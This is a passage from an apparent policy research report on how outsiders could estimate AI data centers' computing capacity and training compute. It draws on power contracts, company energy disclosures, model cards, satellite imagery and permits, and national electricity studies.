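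Amazon's contract with Talen still reveals more about actual use than Meta's contract for Clinton, because a retail supplier provides power that the customer consumes. If the ramp-up goes to plan, Amazon's Pennsylvania sites could be drawing up to 1,920 MW by 2032, for what Talen calls AI and other cloud technologies. The pace of the ramp-up is harder to work out. Power Magazine's *Talen, Amazon Launch $18B Nuclear PPA* puts the contract at $18 billion over 17 years, which would buy 286 million MWh at about $63 each if Amazon took the full volume from the first day. Because of the ramp-up, the true volume is smaller and the price higher, and an outsider who knows only the total cannot work out either one.

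### Gas plants for one campus in Louisiana

Meta's subsidiaries have electric service agreements with Entergy Louisiana, rather than a PPA, to supply the Hyperion campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana, because large customers there buy from a regulated utility. Entergy must ask the Louisiana Public Service Commission for permission to build power plants. The two resulting dockets contain more information about one AI site than any of the nuclear deals do, although Entergy has withheld the most useful numbers.

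The public notice of the second application, Madison Journal's *Filing Notice*, refers only to "a new customer" with a facility in northeast Louisiana. Kunkel (2025), an energy consultant who testified for two groups opposed to the first application, names that application's customer as Laidley LLC, a Meta subsidiary, but the public version of her testimony omits the data center's load in megawatts, its share of Entergy's total demand and its assumed load factor (average demand divided by peak demand). Burgess (2026), who testified for the same groups in the second case, names the customer as Evest LLC, another Meta subsidiary. He reports that its load will reach the full contracted level in September 2031, but the public version omits that level and the graph of the load's growth.

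Both witnesses could give the size and expected opening date of every gas plant. The commission has approved the first three, according to S&P Global's *Louisiana regulators approve new Entergy infrastructure for $10 bil Meta data center* (2025).

| Expected in service | Gas plants | Added (MW) | Running total (MW) | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2028 | Two beside the campus | 1,508 | 1,508 | Approved August 2025 |
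| December 2029 | One at Waterford | 754 | 2,262 | Approved August 2025 |
| March 2030 | Richland 1 and 2 | 1,508 | 3,770 | Vote pending |
| October 2030 | Richland 3 and 4 | 1,508 | 5,278 | Vote pending |
| December 2030 | Pointe Coupee 1 and 2 | 1,508 | 6,786 | Vote pending |
| June 2031 | Pointe Coupee 3 | 754 | 7,540 | Vote pending |

Burgess writes that Entergy designed the second group of plants around the customer's projected maximum demand, so the table gives a rough upper limit on the load figures that Entergy redacted. The last plant would open three months before the load reaches its full level.

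The campus will draw less than 7,540 MW, because a utility needs more generating capacity than its customers' peak demand to cover breakdowns and maintenance. Biz New Orleans' *Meta Plan for 7 More Power Plants Draws Scrutiny* reports that Meta expects 5 gigawatts (GW) of computing capacity at Hyperion. If Meta means IT power, a PUE of 1.2 would bring the whole campus to 6 GW, and the ten plants' capacity would exceed that load by about a quarter. If Meta means the power of the whole campus, their capacity would exceed the load by half. This puts the load between roughly 5 and 7.5 GW, enough to run 3.3 to 4.9 million H100s. The chips of 2031 will differ, and five more years of efficiency gains at the previous section's rates would multiply the computing by 3.2 to 5.4, so future chips are a larger source of uncertainty than the power.

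The plants are also part of Entergy's wider system, and some are far from the campus. When Meta uses less than they produce, the surplus can go to other customers. Adding the renewable projects in the same deal to the gas capacity would also be a mistake, because Entergy planned the gas plants to cover the load without them. Entergy lists up to 2,500 MW of these projects, which Meta has committed to help fund, but they would average only about 600 MW if they were all solar.

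Meta has a financial reason not to exaggerate its needs. According to Burgess, its minimum monthly charges are intended to cover the cost of the new plants, excluding fuel and other running costs, over the agreement's 20 years. Still, he treats the arrival of the load as one of the plan's main uncertainties. The plans have also changed quickly. Kunkel reports that Laidley raised its load by a confidential amount during the first case, and the number of plants has since grown from three to ten.

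Opponents tried to get the calculations behind the forecast. In July 2026 an administrative law judge ordered Meta to hand over its evidence, but Meta objected that the documents could reveal proprietary information. *Louisiana PSC kills ruling* (WWNO, 2026) reports that the commission sided with Meta by three votes to one on 12 August. In early December, *Groups ask judge to halt Louisiana PSC vote* (Hawkins, 2026) reported that local groups had asked a judge to stop the commission's vote on the seven remaining plants, due on 16 December.

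### Why no contract shows a training run

Contracts give information about computing capacity when they tie an amount of power to a named site, as the 300 MW connection at Susquehanna and the Louisiana dockets do. Amazon's current contract with Talen indicates, at best, how much power its sites in one state might draw. The contracts for Crane and Clinton don't give a capacity for any site.

Even a contract for one site covers too long a period to identify a training run. A 15-year agreement could cover more than fifty consecutive 100-day runs, and it sets how much power the buyer may take or must pay for, not how much the buyer uses in a given month. A run the size of the largest in 2025 would use 5 to 8% of the full volume in Amazon's contract with Talen, and Amazon could start or stop it without changing the contract.

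The Louisiana figures give a rough ceiling on one run at the campus. A 5 GW site running for 100 days would use 12 million MWh, enough for about 10^28 FLOP on H100s and perhaps 3 to 5×10^28 on the chips of 2031. Those totals are roughly 100 to 500 times the 10^26 threshold, so Meta could train a regulated model there. The ceiling excludes any computation done at other sites, and Meta would need the same plants if it used the whole campus to answer users' requests.

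## What do the energy figures that companies publish show?

Power contracts cover electricity that a company may use in the future. For electricity already used, outsiders rely mostly on large technology companies' annual sustainability reports, which account for their greenhouse gas emissions. Microsoft and Meta also report electricity use by site. Companies announce new data center capacity in gigawatts, and a few developers publish the energy use or emissions of a single model. Only these single-model figures relate directly to a training run, and few developers of the largest models publish them.

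### Company-wide totals

Google's data centers used 42 terawatt-hours (TWh, a million MWh) in 2025, 38% more than in 2024, according to S&P Global's *Google's search for power sustainability is yielding results, but AI slows progress* (2026). New Project Media's *Google's global electricity consumption grew to 43.6 TWh last year* (2026) reports that data centers used over 97% of the company's electricity. Microsoft's *Environmental Data Fact Sheet 2026* (2026) gives 37.0 TWh for the year to June 2025, and Meta's *2025 Environmental Data Index* (2025) gives 18.4 TWh for 2024.

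New Energy World's *Big tech counts the energy costs of AI* (2026) reports that Amazon's electricity demand rose 35% in 2025. An outsider can estimate the total from the company's water use. Amazon's *2025 Year in Review* gives 0.12 litres of water per kilowatt-hour for its data centers, and Techyes' *Amazon data centers water use* (2026) reports that they consumed 2.5 billion gallons. Dividing the water consumed by the water used per kilowatt-hour gives about 79 TWh. Because both inputs are rounded, the total could be anywhere from 74 to 84 TWh. If Amazon's per-kilowatt-hour figure counts only the energy that reaches its computing equipment, as the usual definition of water efficiency does, the facility total would be nearer 90 TWh. Amazon has not confirmed this estimate.

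| Company | Period | Electricity (TWh) | Growth on the year before | Average power (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, data centers | 2025 | 42 | 38% | 4.8 |
| Microsoft, whole company | July 2024 – June 2025 | 37.0 | 24% | 4.2 |
| Meta, whole company | 2024 | 18.4 | 20% | 2.1 |
| Amazon, data centers (inferred from water use) | 2025 | about 79 | 35% (whole company) | about 9 |

These totals give only a loose upper limit on AI computing. At the 8×10^20 operations per MWh of the earlier 100 MW example, Google's 42 TWh would be enough for 3.4×10^28 FLOP, or 340 times the American states' threshold. But the same data centers also run Search, YouTube and the software of Google's cloud customers. Google named these services in its 2025 report, quoted in Bioterra (2025), when it wrote that its growing electricity needs "aren't solely driven by AI." If AI servers used 15% of the electricity,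 as EPRI's sources estimated for data centers worldwide in 2024, the figure would be 5×10^27 FLOP, and if they used 60%, it would be 2×10^28. Either figure would include both training and inference.

The growth in a company's total electricity use is an imprecise estimate of its new AI use, even though AI is the main reason companies are building so fast. Google's data centers used 11.8 TWh more in 2025 than in 2024, but some of that increase came from services other than AI, which pushes the estimate too high. The estimate could also be too low, because a company that replaces old web servers with AI servers can expand its AI computing without using more electricity overall.

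A company's electricity total also may not match its own AI work. Amazon names Anthropic and OpenAI among the customers that run AI workloads on its infrastructure, so its total includes some of the electricity those companies use. A developer that rents all its chips may have no total to publish, and its training energy is spread across its suppliers' reports.

Companies also count leased data centers differently. Alphabet, Google's parent, reported 44.0 TWh of energy of all kinds for 2025. Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants' Review Report* includes the company's accounting rules, under which purchased electricity at a leased site covers Google's own computing equipment. Google counts emissions from cooling and other overhead at shared sites with its suppliers' emissions. Dividing the whole total by PUE would therefore remove overhead that part of it never included. Where bills or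 meter readings are missing, Alphabet estimates electricity from floor area, which could be a poor guide for an AI hall because it draws much more power per square metre than an ordinary one.

Companies also publish the figures late. Deloitte, Microsoft's auditor, signed its review in July 2026, so electricity that a Microsoft site used in July 2024 did not appear in the published total until two years later. Google's report for 2025 came out six months after the year ended. Most developers would have released a model well before the energy used to train it appeared in either report.

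### Electricity by site

Meta's index lists annual electricity use from 2020 to 2024 for each of the company's 18 owned data centers. The campus in Prineville, Oregon, used the most, with 1.73 million MWh in 2024, an average of 197 MW. Microsoft's 2026 fact sheet has a similar table covering 29 locations for the year to June 2025. The additional tables in Microsoft's *2025 Environmental Data Fact Sheet* (2025) broke electricity use down only by world region, so the list of locations appears to be new.

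Microsoft used more electricity in Boydton, Virginia, than at any of its other locations, at 3.11 million MWh, or 355 MW on average. With that figure, an outsider can calculate that Constellation's agreement to match up to 35% of the site's electricity use with nuclear power, hour by hour, covers at most about 1.1 million MWh a year, or 124 MW on average. The average draw also implies that the site's capacity is at least 355 MW. But Microsoft runs ordinary cloud services at Boydton too, and the table doesn't separate them from AI.

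The table is more useful for ruling out large training runs than for identifying them. Under the earlier section's most generous assumptions (B200 chips, 8-bit numbers, 50% utilisation and a PUE of 1.1), a run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 24,000 MWh. Nine of the 29 locations used less than that all year, including Atlanta, Sydney, Madrid and Vienna. So Microsoft's owned data centers in those nine locations couldn't have hosted a complete run above the American threshold, though they could have hosted part of one. The other 20 used enough electricity for a complete run, but that doesn't mean they trained anything.

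Leased buildings limit even this conclusion. The table leaves out sites that Microsoft rents and the power it uses to test new equipment. The listed locations add up to 15.9 million MWh, or 43% of the company's electricity use. S&P Global (2026) describes leasing as a growing part of Microsoft's strategy. Meta reports its leased data centers as a single line, which rose from 10% of its electricity in 2022 to 17% in 2024. A company can therefore report a low figure for a site it owns while training a large model in a leased data center in the same city.

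Where Microsoft lacks primary data, it estimates some of the energy figures in its table from a location's capacity in megawatts. Anyone who worked backward from such an estimate would only recover Microsoft's own assumption about how hard the machines were working. The fact sheet doesn't identify which rows contain estimates, and Deloitte's review doesn't cover the table.

Annual figures can also mislead outsiders about where a company is expanding. Electricity use at Meta's site in New Albany, Ohio, fell by a third in 2024, from 793,000 to 521,000 MWh, with no explanation in the index. But in July 2025 Meta announced that its Prometheus AI cluster there would reach about 1 GW.

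### Capacity announced in gigawatts

The gigawatt figures that companies announce usually describe the most power their equipment or sites will be able to draw, often years in the future. Amazon writes that it added over 1.2 GW of data center capacity in the fourth quarter of 2025. If all of that were facility power for H100s, it could run about 825,000 of them at Amazon's average PUE of 1.14.

The real number of chips is probably quite different, because Amazon doesn't separate AI capacity from the rest and also designs its own AI chips. Compute per megawatt also depends on the generation of those chips. Amazon claims that its Trainium3 performs four times better per megawatt than its predecessor, though it may not be measuring performance in FLOP.

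Figures for one campus can also differ because they refer to different dates. Blackridge Research's *Top 5 Meta Data Center Projects 2026* (2026) reports that Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana should have over 2 GW of compute capacity by 2030 and could later reach the 5 GW given in the previous section. An outsider who assumes 5 GW for 2030 could therefore overestimate the campus's capacity by a factor of more than two.

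Adding up announcements is even riskier. In September and October 2025, OpenAI announced agreements for at least 10 GW of Nvidia systems, 6 GW of AMD chips and 10 GW of chips it was designing with Broadcom. These were multi-year plans for hardware, and OpenAI separately announced data center sites that will need hardware like this. Adding the two sets of announcements together could therefore count the same power twice.

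### From one model's energy back to its compute

Figures for a single model allow a direct test of the method. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, a language model with 405 billion parameters, in July 2024. In the model card, a summary that accompanies the model, Meta reported that training took 30.84 million H100-hours and caused 8,930 tonnes of location-based emissions, which are calculated from the average emissions of the local grid. Meta also reported zero market-based emissions, which take clean-energy purchases into account. The market-based figure is useless for estimating compute, since it would be zero for any amount of training if Meta bought enough clean energy to match.

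*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on the same models, reports a training compute of 3.8×10^25 FLOP. This matches the standard calculation of six operations per parameter for each of the 15.6 trillion word fragments in the training data, so it doesn't depend on the energy figure.

The model card doesn't give the energy in megawatt-hours, but it says Meta used the chips' rated power, adjusted for PUE. At 700 watts each, 30.84 million chip-hours come to 21.6 GWh, and Meta's average PUE of 1.08 raises this to 23.3 GWh. The 8,930 tonnes of emissions then imply 0.38 tonnes per MWh. This is plausible, since dividing location-based emissions by electricity use for each site in Meta's index gives 0.27 tonnes per MWh in Virginia and North Carolina and 0.42 in Iowa and Nebraska.

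Someone who knew only the emissions figure and that Meta trained the model at one of its American sites could therefore have narrowed the energy use to between 21 and 33 GWh. The implied carbon intensity of 0.38 almost matches the figure for Meta's campus at Stanton Springs, Georgia, but the national average was about the same, so the match does not show that the run took place there.

The next step is to convert the energy into operations, assuming H100s, 16-bit numbers and 35% utilisation.

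| Energy figure and method | Estimate (10^25 FLOP) | Ratio to Meta's 3.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 23.3 GWh, treated as a meter reading for the whole site | 2.1 | 0.56 |
| 23.3 GWh, treated as chips and cooling only | 3.8 | 1.01 |
| The same, with utilisation of 25% to 50% | 2.7–5.5 | 0.72–1.44 |
| 33 GWh, a likely meter reading for the whole site | 3.0 | 0.78 |

The first estimate is too low because Meta's energy figure leaves out the server overhead that the standard formula assumes is included. An outsider who knows how Meta calculated the figure gets an estimate within 1% of the published compute. But Meta derived the energy from chip-hours, so the calculation turns it back into chip-hours and tests only the assumed utilisation. The model's actual utilisation works out at 34.6%, within EPRI's range of 30 to 40%.

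The last row is closer to what an outsider would see in real electricity data. It uses the 990 watts per chip that Latif and colleagues measured at Brookhaven, which would put the run at about 33 GWh including cooling. The standard formula converts that to 3.0×10^25 FLOP, which is 22% too low but within the 30% error that the European Commission accepts from developers. This estimate would correctly place the model above the EU's threshold and below the American one.

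But the outsider would first need an energy figure for that run alone. A 33 GWh run is 0.2% of Meta's electricity use in 2024. It would be 2% of the annual figure at Prineville and 7% at the site in Luleå, Sweden. The company total and the site table would therefore not have revealed the run.

The same method works less well for a later model. Meta's model card for Llama 4 Scout, released in April 2025, gives 5.0 million H100-hours, 1,354 tonnes of location-based emissions and about 40 trillion word fragments of training data, but no training compute. Scout is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 17 billion of its 109 billion parameters for each fragment, so the standard calculation gives about 4.1×10^24 FLOP. The estimate from chip-hours, assuming 35% utilisation, is 6.2×10^24 FLOP, which is 50% too high.

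The two figures would agree only if utilisation were 23%. Mixture-of-experts models can spend more time moving data between chips, which would lower utilisation. The chip-hours may also cover work that the fragment count leaves out, such as fine-tuning after the main run. Outsiders can't tell how much each contributed. They also needed the amount of training data and the model's design to discover the error, and could have calculated the compute from those without any energy figure.

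### Why energy per prompt reveals almost nothing about training

In August 2025 Google estimated that the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, about as much as a 100-watt television uses in nine seconds. The estimate covers the AI chips, the rest of the server, idle reserve machines, and cooling. Google says the estimate applies to a single point in time and has not been independently verified.

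Energy per prompt measures inference, and it depends on the length of the answer, the chips, the size of the model and how many requests the chips handle together. Two models could use the same energy per prompt even if one had taken ten times as much training compute. Google reported that its energy per median prompt fell by a factor of 33 between May 2024 and May 2025, but this doesn't mean that its training compute fell by the same factor.

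In principle, an outsider could get a hint of a model's size from its energy per prompt, and the size could help to estimate its training compute. But they would also need to know the hardware and the length of the median answer, and would still have to guess how much data Google used for training.

An outsider can't use Google's median of 0.24 watt-hours per prompt to subtract inference from the company's total energy use and treat the rest as training. At that rate, a billion prompts a day would use 88 GWh a year, about 0.2% of what Google's data centers used in 2025. But the average could be much higher than the median if a small share of prompts leads to very long answers, and the estimate excludes images, video and AI summaries in Search. Even if all of these were counted exactly, the remainder would include YouTube and Google's cloud customers as well as training.

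### How many developers publish figures for a model

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which scores companies on what they disclose about their main models, found that 10 of 14 disclosed none of the key information on environmental impact. They were AI21 Labs, Alibaba, Amazon, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. Google and Amazon are included even though they publish sustainability reports, because the index covers the impact of building a model.

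Only IBM and Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, disclosed the compute, energy and water use of their final training run. Neither develops any of the largest models, and the index found training compute least transparent for the models that used the most of it. Nine of the 14 companies named their compute provider, which was the only compute question that more than half of them answered. An outsider who knows the provider can identify whose sustainability report includes the training energy, but not what share of the reported total it makes up.

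The index attributes these differences mostly to companies' own choices, because some firms disclose far more than others under similar conditions. AI21 Labs is one of the more open companies about how people use its models, but it disclosed nothing about the models' environmental impact.

Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues (2025) found in *Misinformation by Omission* that transparency about models' environmental impact had declined as the models grew. They also found that 84% of May 2025 usage on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, went to models with no environmental disclosure. This figure excludes the developers' own apps, where most people use these models, so it is a rough guide to the whole market.

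Luccioni and colleagues argue that the lack of data leads people to repeat rough estimates as facts, often without the assumptions behind them. The Llama test shows how this could also happen with a published figure. Someone who quoted the 23.3 GWh as the site's electricity use would understate the likely amount by about 30%. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document energy consumption, but that documentation goes to authorities on request, not to the public.

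## How closely can analysts estimate a data center's computing capacity without the operator's data?

Companies seldom publish electricity figures for single sites, but analysts can use satellite images and public permits to estimate the power capacity of a large AI data center, usually to within a factor of 1.4. They can then infer roughly how many chips it could hold. Epoch AI does this site by site. Researchers at Harvard instead estimate electricity use for a list of American sites, and researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimate it for the whole country. None of the three groups measures how much computing a site did.

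### Finding a site

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its researchers learn of data centers from company announcements, news reports, social media posts and commercial databases. These sources sometimes give only a city or county. After the New York Times alerted them to Amazon data centers in Mississippi, the researchers scanned images of Madison County until they saw a large area of freshly cleared land. The buildings on it matched an Amazon data center they had already identified in Indiana. They also find sites by accident, as when they came across nearby Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus cluster in New Albany, Ohio.

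Analysts can distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory by its combination of cooling equipment on the roof or around the walls, a row of backup generators, and a substation (where high-voltage power arrives from the grid). Ordinary cloud data centers have these features too, so analysts need other evidence, such as news reports or the site's age, to tell whether a building is used for AI. Epoch AI mostly lists sites that opened in 2024 or later and adds a planned site only after construction has started.

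Free images from Sentinel-2, a European satellite, are too coarse for counting equipment, but new ones appear often enough for the researchers to tell when crews cleared the land and when each building got its roof. Large sites open in stages over months or years, so a site's capacity during a particular training run may have been a fraction of its final capacity.

### From cooling fans to power

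Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so the operator has to install enough cooling to remove it. Epoch AI buys images in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres or less, sharp enough to count the fans on a cooling unit. At OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, rows of rectangular units have 24 fans each, which identifies them as air-cooled chillers.

The researchers collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and found that a unit's capacity depends closely on its type, the number and diameter of its fans, and the floor space it takes up. They multiply the estimated capacity of one unit by the number of units:

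IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the cooling equipment also has to remove. Peak PUE is the site's total power capacity divided by its IT power capacity. It is slightly higher than the average PUE that companies publish, because cooling takes more power on hot days. Without other evidence, Epoch AI assumes 1.2 for hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon) and 1.4 for everyone else. The choice matters most when the researchers know only the total capacity. A site with 147 MW of total capacity has 122 MW of IT capacity at a peak PUE of 1.2 but 105 MW at 1.4.

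One of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch AI used these figures to estimate a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit for the site lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which is equivalent to 211.7 MW under the industry's standard conversion, less than 1% more. Cooling capacity lies between IT power and facility power, so with a peak PUE of 1.2 the building's IT power would be between 175 and 210 MW.

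Analysts can also estimate a site's power capacity from its permits. Operators normally need an air-quality permit for their backup diesel generators, and the documents list the number of generators and the capacity of each. Sixty generators of 2.5 MW would suggest a site of about 150 MW, if the operator wants to keep everything running during a blackout. Operators of the largest AI sites increasingly install much less backup than the full site would need, so an estimate based on the permit alone would be too low. Gas turbines need a permit too, and the applications often include blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the owner's name.

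### From power to chips

Sometimes the operator or a supplier has disclosed the type and number of chips. Epoch AI can then calculate the IT power directly, which it trusts more than the cooling estimate:

IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14

The factor of 1.14 covers computing equipment outside the AI servers. More often the researchers know only the power, and run the calculation the other way:

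number of chips = IT power ÷ (rated power per chip × server overhead × 1.14)

For an H100, the divisor is 700 watts multiplied by overhead factors of 1.82 and 1.14, or about 1,450 watts. The combined multiplier of 2.08 is close to the 2.03 that Pilz and colleagues used. For servers that don't use Nvidia chips, Epoch AI replaces both overheads with a single factor of 1.74, taken from the specifications of Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack. A building with the same cooling capacity as Google's Omaha building would hold between 120,000 and 145,000 H100s if it held only H100s.

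The researchers infer the chip type from the owner and the date. Epoch AI separately estimates which companies own which chips, and assumes that chips go into use one quarter after their sale. It would therefore assume B200s in a Microsoft site that opened by the second quarter of 2025, and a mix of two generations of Google's own chips in a Google site that opened in early 2026. It then converts the total to H100-equivalents:

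H100-equivalents = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip ÷ 1.979×10^15

Both speeds are for 8-bit numbers, because Epoch AI believes that most of the largest training runs now use them.

The ownership estimates aren't fully independent of the site estimates. Epoch AI estimated how many chips xAI owns by analysing xAI's data centers, and its figures for Amazon are partly based on Amazon's data centers. It avoids circular reasoning by using only the independent parts of the ownership data. Others who use both datasets need to do the same, because a match between the two xAI estimates wouldn't confirm either one.

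### How accurate the estimates are

Epoch AI's cooling capacity estimates were nearly exact for the two sites where it has learned the true value. For other sites, it compared its cooling estimates with reference values, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips, and the estimates were 77% to 118% of the reference. Further analysis suggests that 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the actual value. For an estimate of 100 MW, that range is 71 to 140 MW.

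These results probably make the method look slightly more accurate than it is. The largest error was higher at first, and the researchers then adjusted the model using theory and the same reference data. A model usually fits the cases used to adjust it better than it fits new ones. Based on the product specifications, estimates could be off by up to a factor of two in either direction, depending on how the operator runs the equipment, but Epoch AI hasn't seen errors that large.

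Estimates of computing capacity are less certain than estimates of power because analysts may misidentify the chips. If they mistook B200s for H100s and another error lowered the estimate by a factor of 1.4, the result would be too low by a factor of 2.2.

The researchers' estimates are better when they have several sources for one site. For Abilene, they have six sources for facility power per building, with values from 139 to 190 MW. Some are direct reports, and others are calculations based on the cooling equipment or the chips. The researchers chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy value.

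These estimates are precise enough for some questions. Under the H100 assumptions of the earlier 100 MW example, a building drawing 147 MW could perform 10^26 FLOP, the American states' threshold, in 35 days. It would take 37 days at 139 MW and 27 days at 190 MW. By any of the six estimates, one building could complete a regulated training run within six weeks.

### What the method misses

The worst error that Epoch AI describes came from misidentifying equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers and calculated 1.5 GW, which they noticed was wrong because it was unrealistic for a building of that size. A similar mistake that doubled the estimate for a smaller building might look plausible and go unnoticed.

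Amazon's standard buildings are a more lasting problem. They have no obvious cooling fans outside, and Epoch AI's cooling model doesn't cover them, yet one building can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium chips. The method is therefore weakest for Amazon, which probably uses more electricity than Google, Microsoft or Meta. Epoch AI expects this building design to become less practical as chips draw more power in the same space.

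Satellite images also don't show who uses the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing from companies such as Oracle and Amazon, and the terms for individual data centers are often secret. Even an accurate estimate of a site's capacity therefore doesn't show how much computing any one developer has.

Epoch AI's catalogue is missing many sites. Epoch AI compared the computing capacity of its listed sites with its estimate of all AI chips sold, and put its coverage at 46% of the world's AI computing capacity as of 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Koopmanschap and Barten gave a lower figure of 15%, but they counted chips rather than computing capacity, and the catalogue has probably grown since. Pilz and colleagues, who relied mainly on public reports of chip numbers, covered only 10 to 20% of global capacity in March 2025. Most of the sites Epoch AI lists are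 in the United States. Sites under 100 MW attract less news, and together they could hold a significant amount of computing capacity. Local governments also differ in whether they put permits online.

Operators also change their plans. Microsoft paused construction of the second phase at Fairwater in January 2025, so an analyst relying on the original schedule would have expected that capacity too early.

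### Estimating electricity use from a list of sites

To estimate a site's energy use, analysts have to convert its capacity into average power draw. Guidi, Dominici and colleagues (2026) did this for 403 American sites in the year to April 2025 in *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers*. The Harvard-led team bought a list of 675 large data centers from Baxtel, a commercial database, checked the locations against satellite and aerial images and a public map of building outlines, and kept the sites whose size they could establish. Baxtel had power capacities for 397 of these, and the team estimated the other six with a statistical model based on floor area, climate and grid region.

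Tests of that model suggest that a building's size alone gives only a rough estimate of its capacity. When the team hid the capacity of some sites and predicted it from the rest, the average error was 10 to 14 MW, for sites that average 40 MW. Only half of the sites have between 1.1 and 2.1 kilowatts of capacity per square metre. Floor area is therefore a much less accurate guide to capacity than the number of fans.

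For each site, the team multiplied power capacity by the 8,760 hours in a year and by a load factor, defined here as average power draw divided by the site's capacity. They had no metered data to calculate the load factor, so they tried four values.

| Load factor | Basis | 403 sites (TWh a year) | Virginia's 142 sites (TWh a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | Ordinary servers, site built for their rated power | 68 | 17 |
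| 0.58 | Ordinary servers, site built for their measured maximum | 82 | 21 |
| 0.663 | Average draw of the servers alone | 93 | 24 |
| 0.70 | Many sites training AI models | 99 | 25 |

Guidi and colleagues' central estimate assumes that data centers draw an average of 58% of their maximum power, which gives 82 TWh, about 1.8% of American electricity use. An earlier draft, *Assessing the Carbon Emissions of United States Hyperscale Data Centers*, used 66.3% and gave 93.66 TWh for the same number of sites, so changing this one assumption lowered the total by 12%. The higher percentage was calculated for servers that run at full load for about 49% of the hours and draw a third of their maximum power the rest of the time. A whole site draws a smaller share of its maximum than its servers do, because its electrical equipment also has spare capacity for the hottest days and for future servers.

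The team used International Energy Agency figures to estimate that all such data centers in the country use about 120 TWh. By that estimate, the 403 sites account for 56% to 82% of the electricity, depending on the load factor. The team can't separate AI from ordinary cloud computing at any site. Their agreement with Baxtel also prevents them from publishing individual sites' capacities, so outsiders can't check each one as they can with Epoch AI's.

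The study's figure for Virginia can be checked against a utility's own records. The study's sites in the state used 21 TWh, which Grist puts at about 15% of the electricity sold there. Dominion Energy, the state's largest electricity seller, estimates that data centers bought 28% of the electricity its Virginia subsidiary sold last year. The percentages aren't directly comparable, because Dominion serves only part of the state and counts all data centers, including the smaller ones the study leaves out.

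A comparison in gigawatts avoids some of these problems. Blackwell (2026), who heads Dominion's data center practice, wrote to the regional grid operator that Dominion's data center customers drew 4 GW at their combined peak in 2025. The study's 21 TWh is an average of 2.4 GW for the whole state. Dominion's customers alone would reach that average by running at 60% of their peak, and they probably average more than that because data centers run day and night. Using the highest load factor in the table would raise the study's average to only 2.9 GW.

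Missing sites are therefore the more likely explanation. At a load factor of 0.58, 21 TWh implies about 4.1 GW of capacity in Virginia, barely more than the peak Dominion recorded from its own customers, although sites normally have much more capacity than they use.

### Counting equipment instead of buildings

Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, avoid the problem of missing sites by starting from equipment sales. The Berkeley team uses a market research firm's records of servers and AI chips shipped each year, and assumes that an AI chip stays in use for five years. They estimate how many machines are switched on, multiply by each type's average power draw, add storage and network equipment, and multiply by PUE. They estimate that data centers used 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7% of American electricity use. This covers data centers of every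 size, so it should be well above the Harvard total.

The main uncertainty is the number of chips. Market researchers often estimate total revenue and divide it by a modelled average price, so an error in the price causes an error in the count. The 2024 figure was at the low end of the Berkeley group's previous estimate, mainly because the firm had reduced its count of chips shipped in 2023 and 2024. Chips that companies design for themselves, like Google's, are even harder to count because the manufacturers report their revenue without saying who bought what. The firm's data also list all of these chips as being in the United States, although Google offers its chips to customers in data centers abroad.

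Forecasts vary even more. The International Energy Agency used a similar method in early 2025 and projected about 430 TWh for 2030, while Smith and colleagues now project 649 TWh. They also calculated that if AI servers answering users' requests worked harder and drew more power at idle, the 2030 figure would rise to 782 TWh, a fifth more electricity with the same number of machines and no extra capacity.

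Smith and colleagues warn that it is hard to convert between energy and power capacity. Their best estimate is that data centers use about 50% of the grid capacity they have requested, but they describe the evidence as thin. That share is a looser measure than the Harvard team's load factor, because companies request more capacity than their equipment needs. The two studies are not fully independent, since the Harvard team took its central load factor partly from modelling by Newkirk, who co-wrote the Berkeley report.

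The Berkeley method produces a total, which analysts can compare with a list of sites to estimate how much the list covers, much as Epoch AI uses chip sales to estimate its own coverage. It provides no information about any single data center.

### An earlier case: Soviet uranium enrichment

CIA analysts had a similar problem in the 1950s, when they tried to estimate the output of Soviet nuclear plants from the electricity those plants received. *The Decryption of a Picture*, Lowenhaupt's article in the agency's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, describes how his colleague Charles Reeves did it. In August 1958 Reeves, who had once controlled power flows for Boston's electricity company, saw a Soviet magazine's photograph of a control room in the Urals. A diagram of the regional grid covered the wall, but censors had taped over the names and meters.

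Reeves matched the symbols on the diagram to power stations using over a hundred references in Soviet newspapers and journals, reports from returned prisoners of war, and photographs taken from balloons. In April 1959 he estimated that the uranium enrichment plant at Verkh Neyvinsk received 1,000 MW, plus or minus 15%. That July a U-2 spy plane photographed the site, and the images indicated that his estimate was about 10% too high.

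Power was a good guide to output there because, as Lowenhaupt writes, a plant's production of fissile material is directly proportional to the power it consumes. Enrichment plants of this type pumped uranium gas through porous barriers around the clock, so their load hardly varied. The analysts could also compare the plant with an American one of the same kind at Oak Ridge. AI chips have no such constant ratio, because operations per joule vary with the chip and the job. The U-2 images confirmed Reeves's estimate of the power but not of the uranium, so his success is a precedent for estimating power, which Epoch AI already does well.

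### What operators' energy data would add

Images and permits are more current than companies' annual reports. Analysts can see a new cooling unit within weeks, and a permit may reveal a building before it exists, whereas Microsoft's site figures can appear two years after the electricity was used. But images show how much electricity a site could use, not how much it does use. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones to tell whether a site is running, but this falls far short of measuring how much computing it does.

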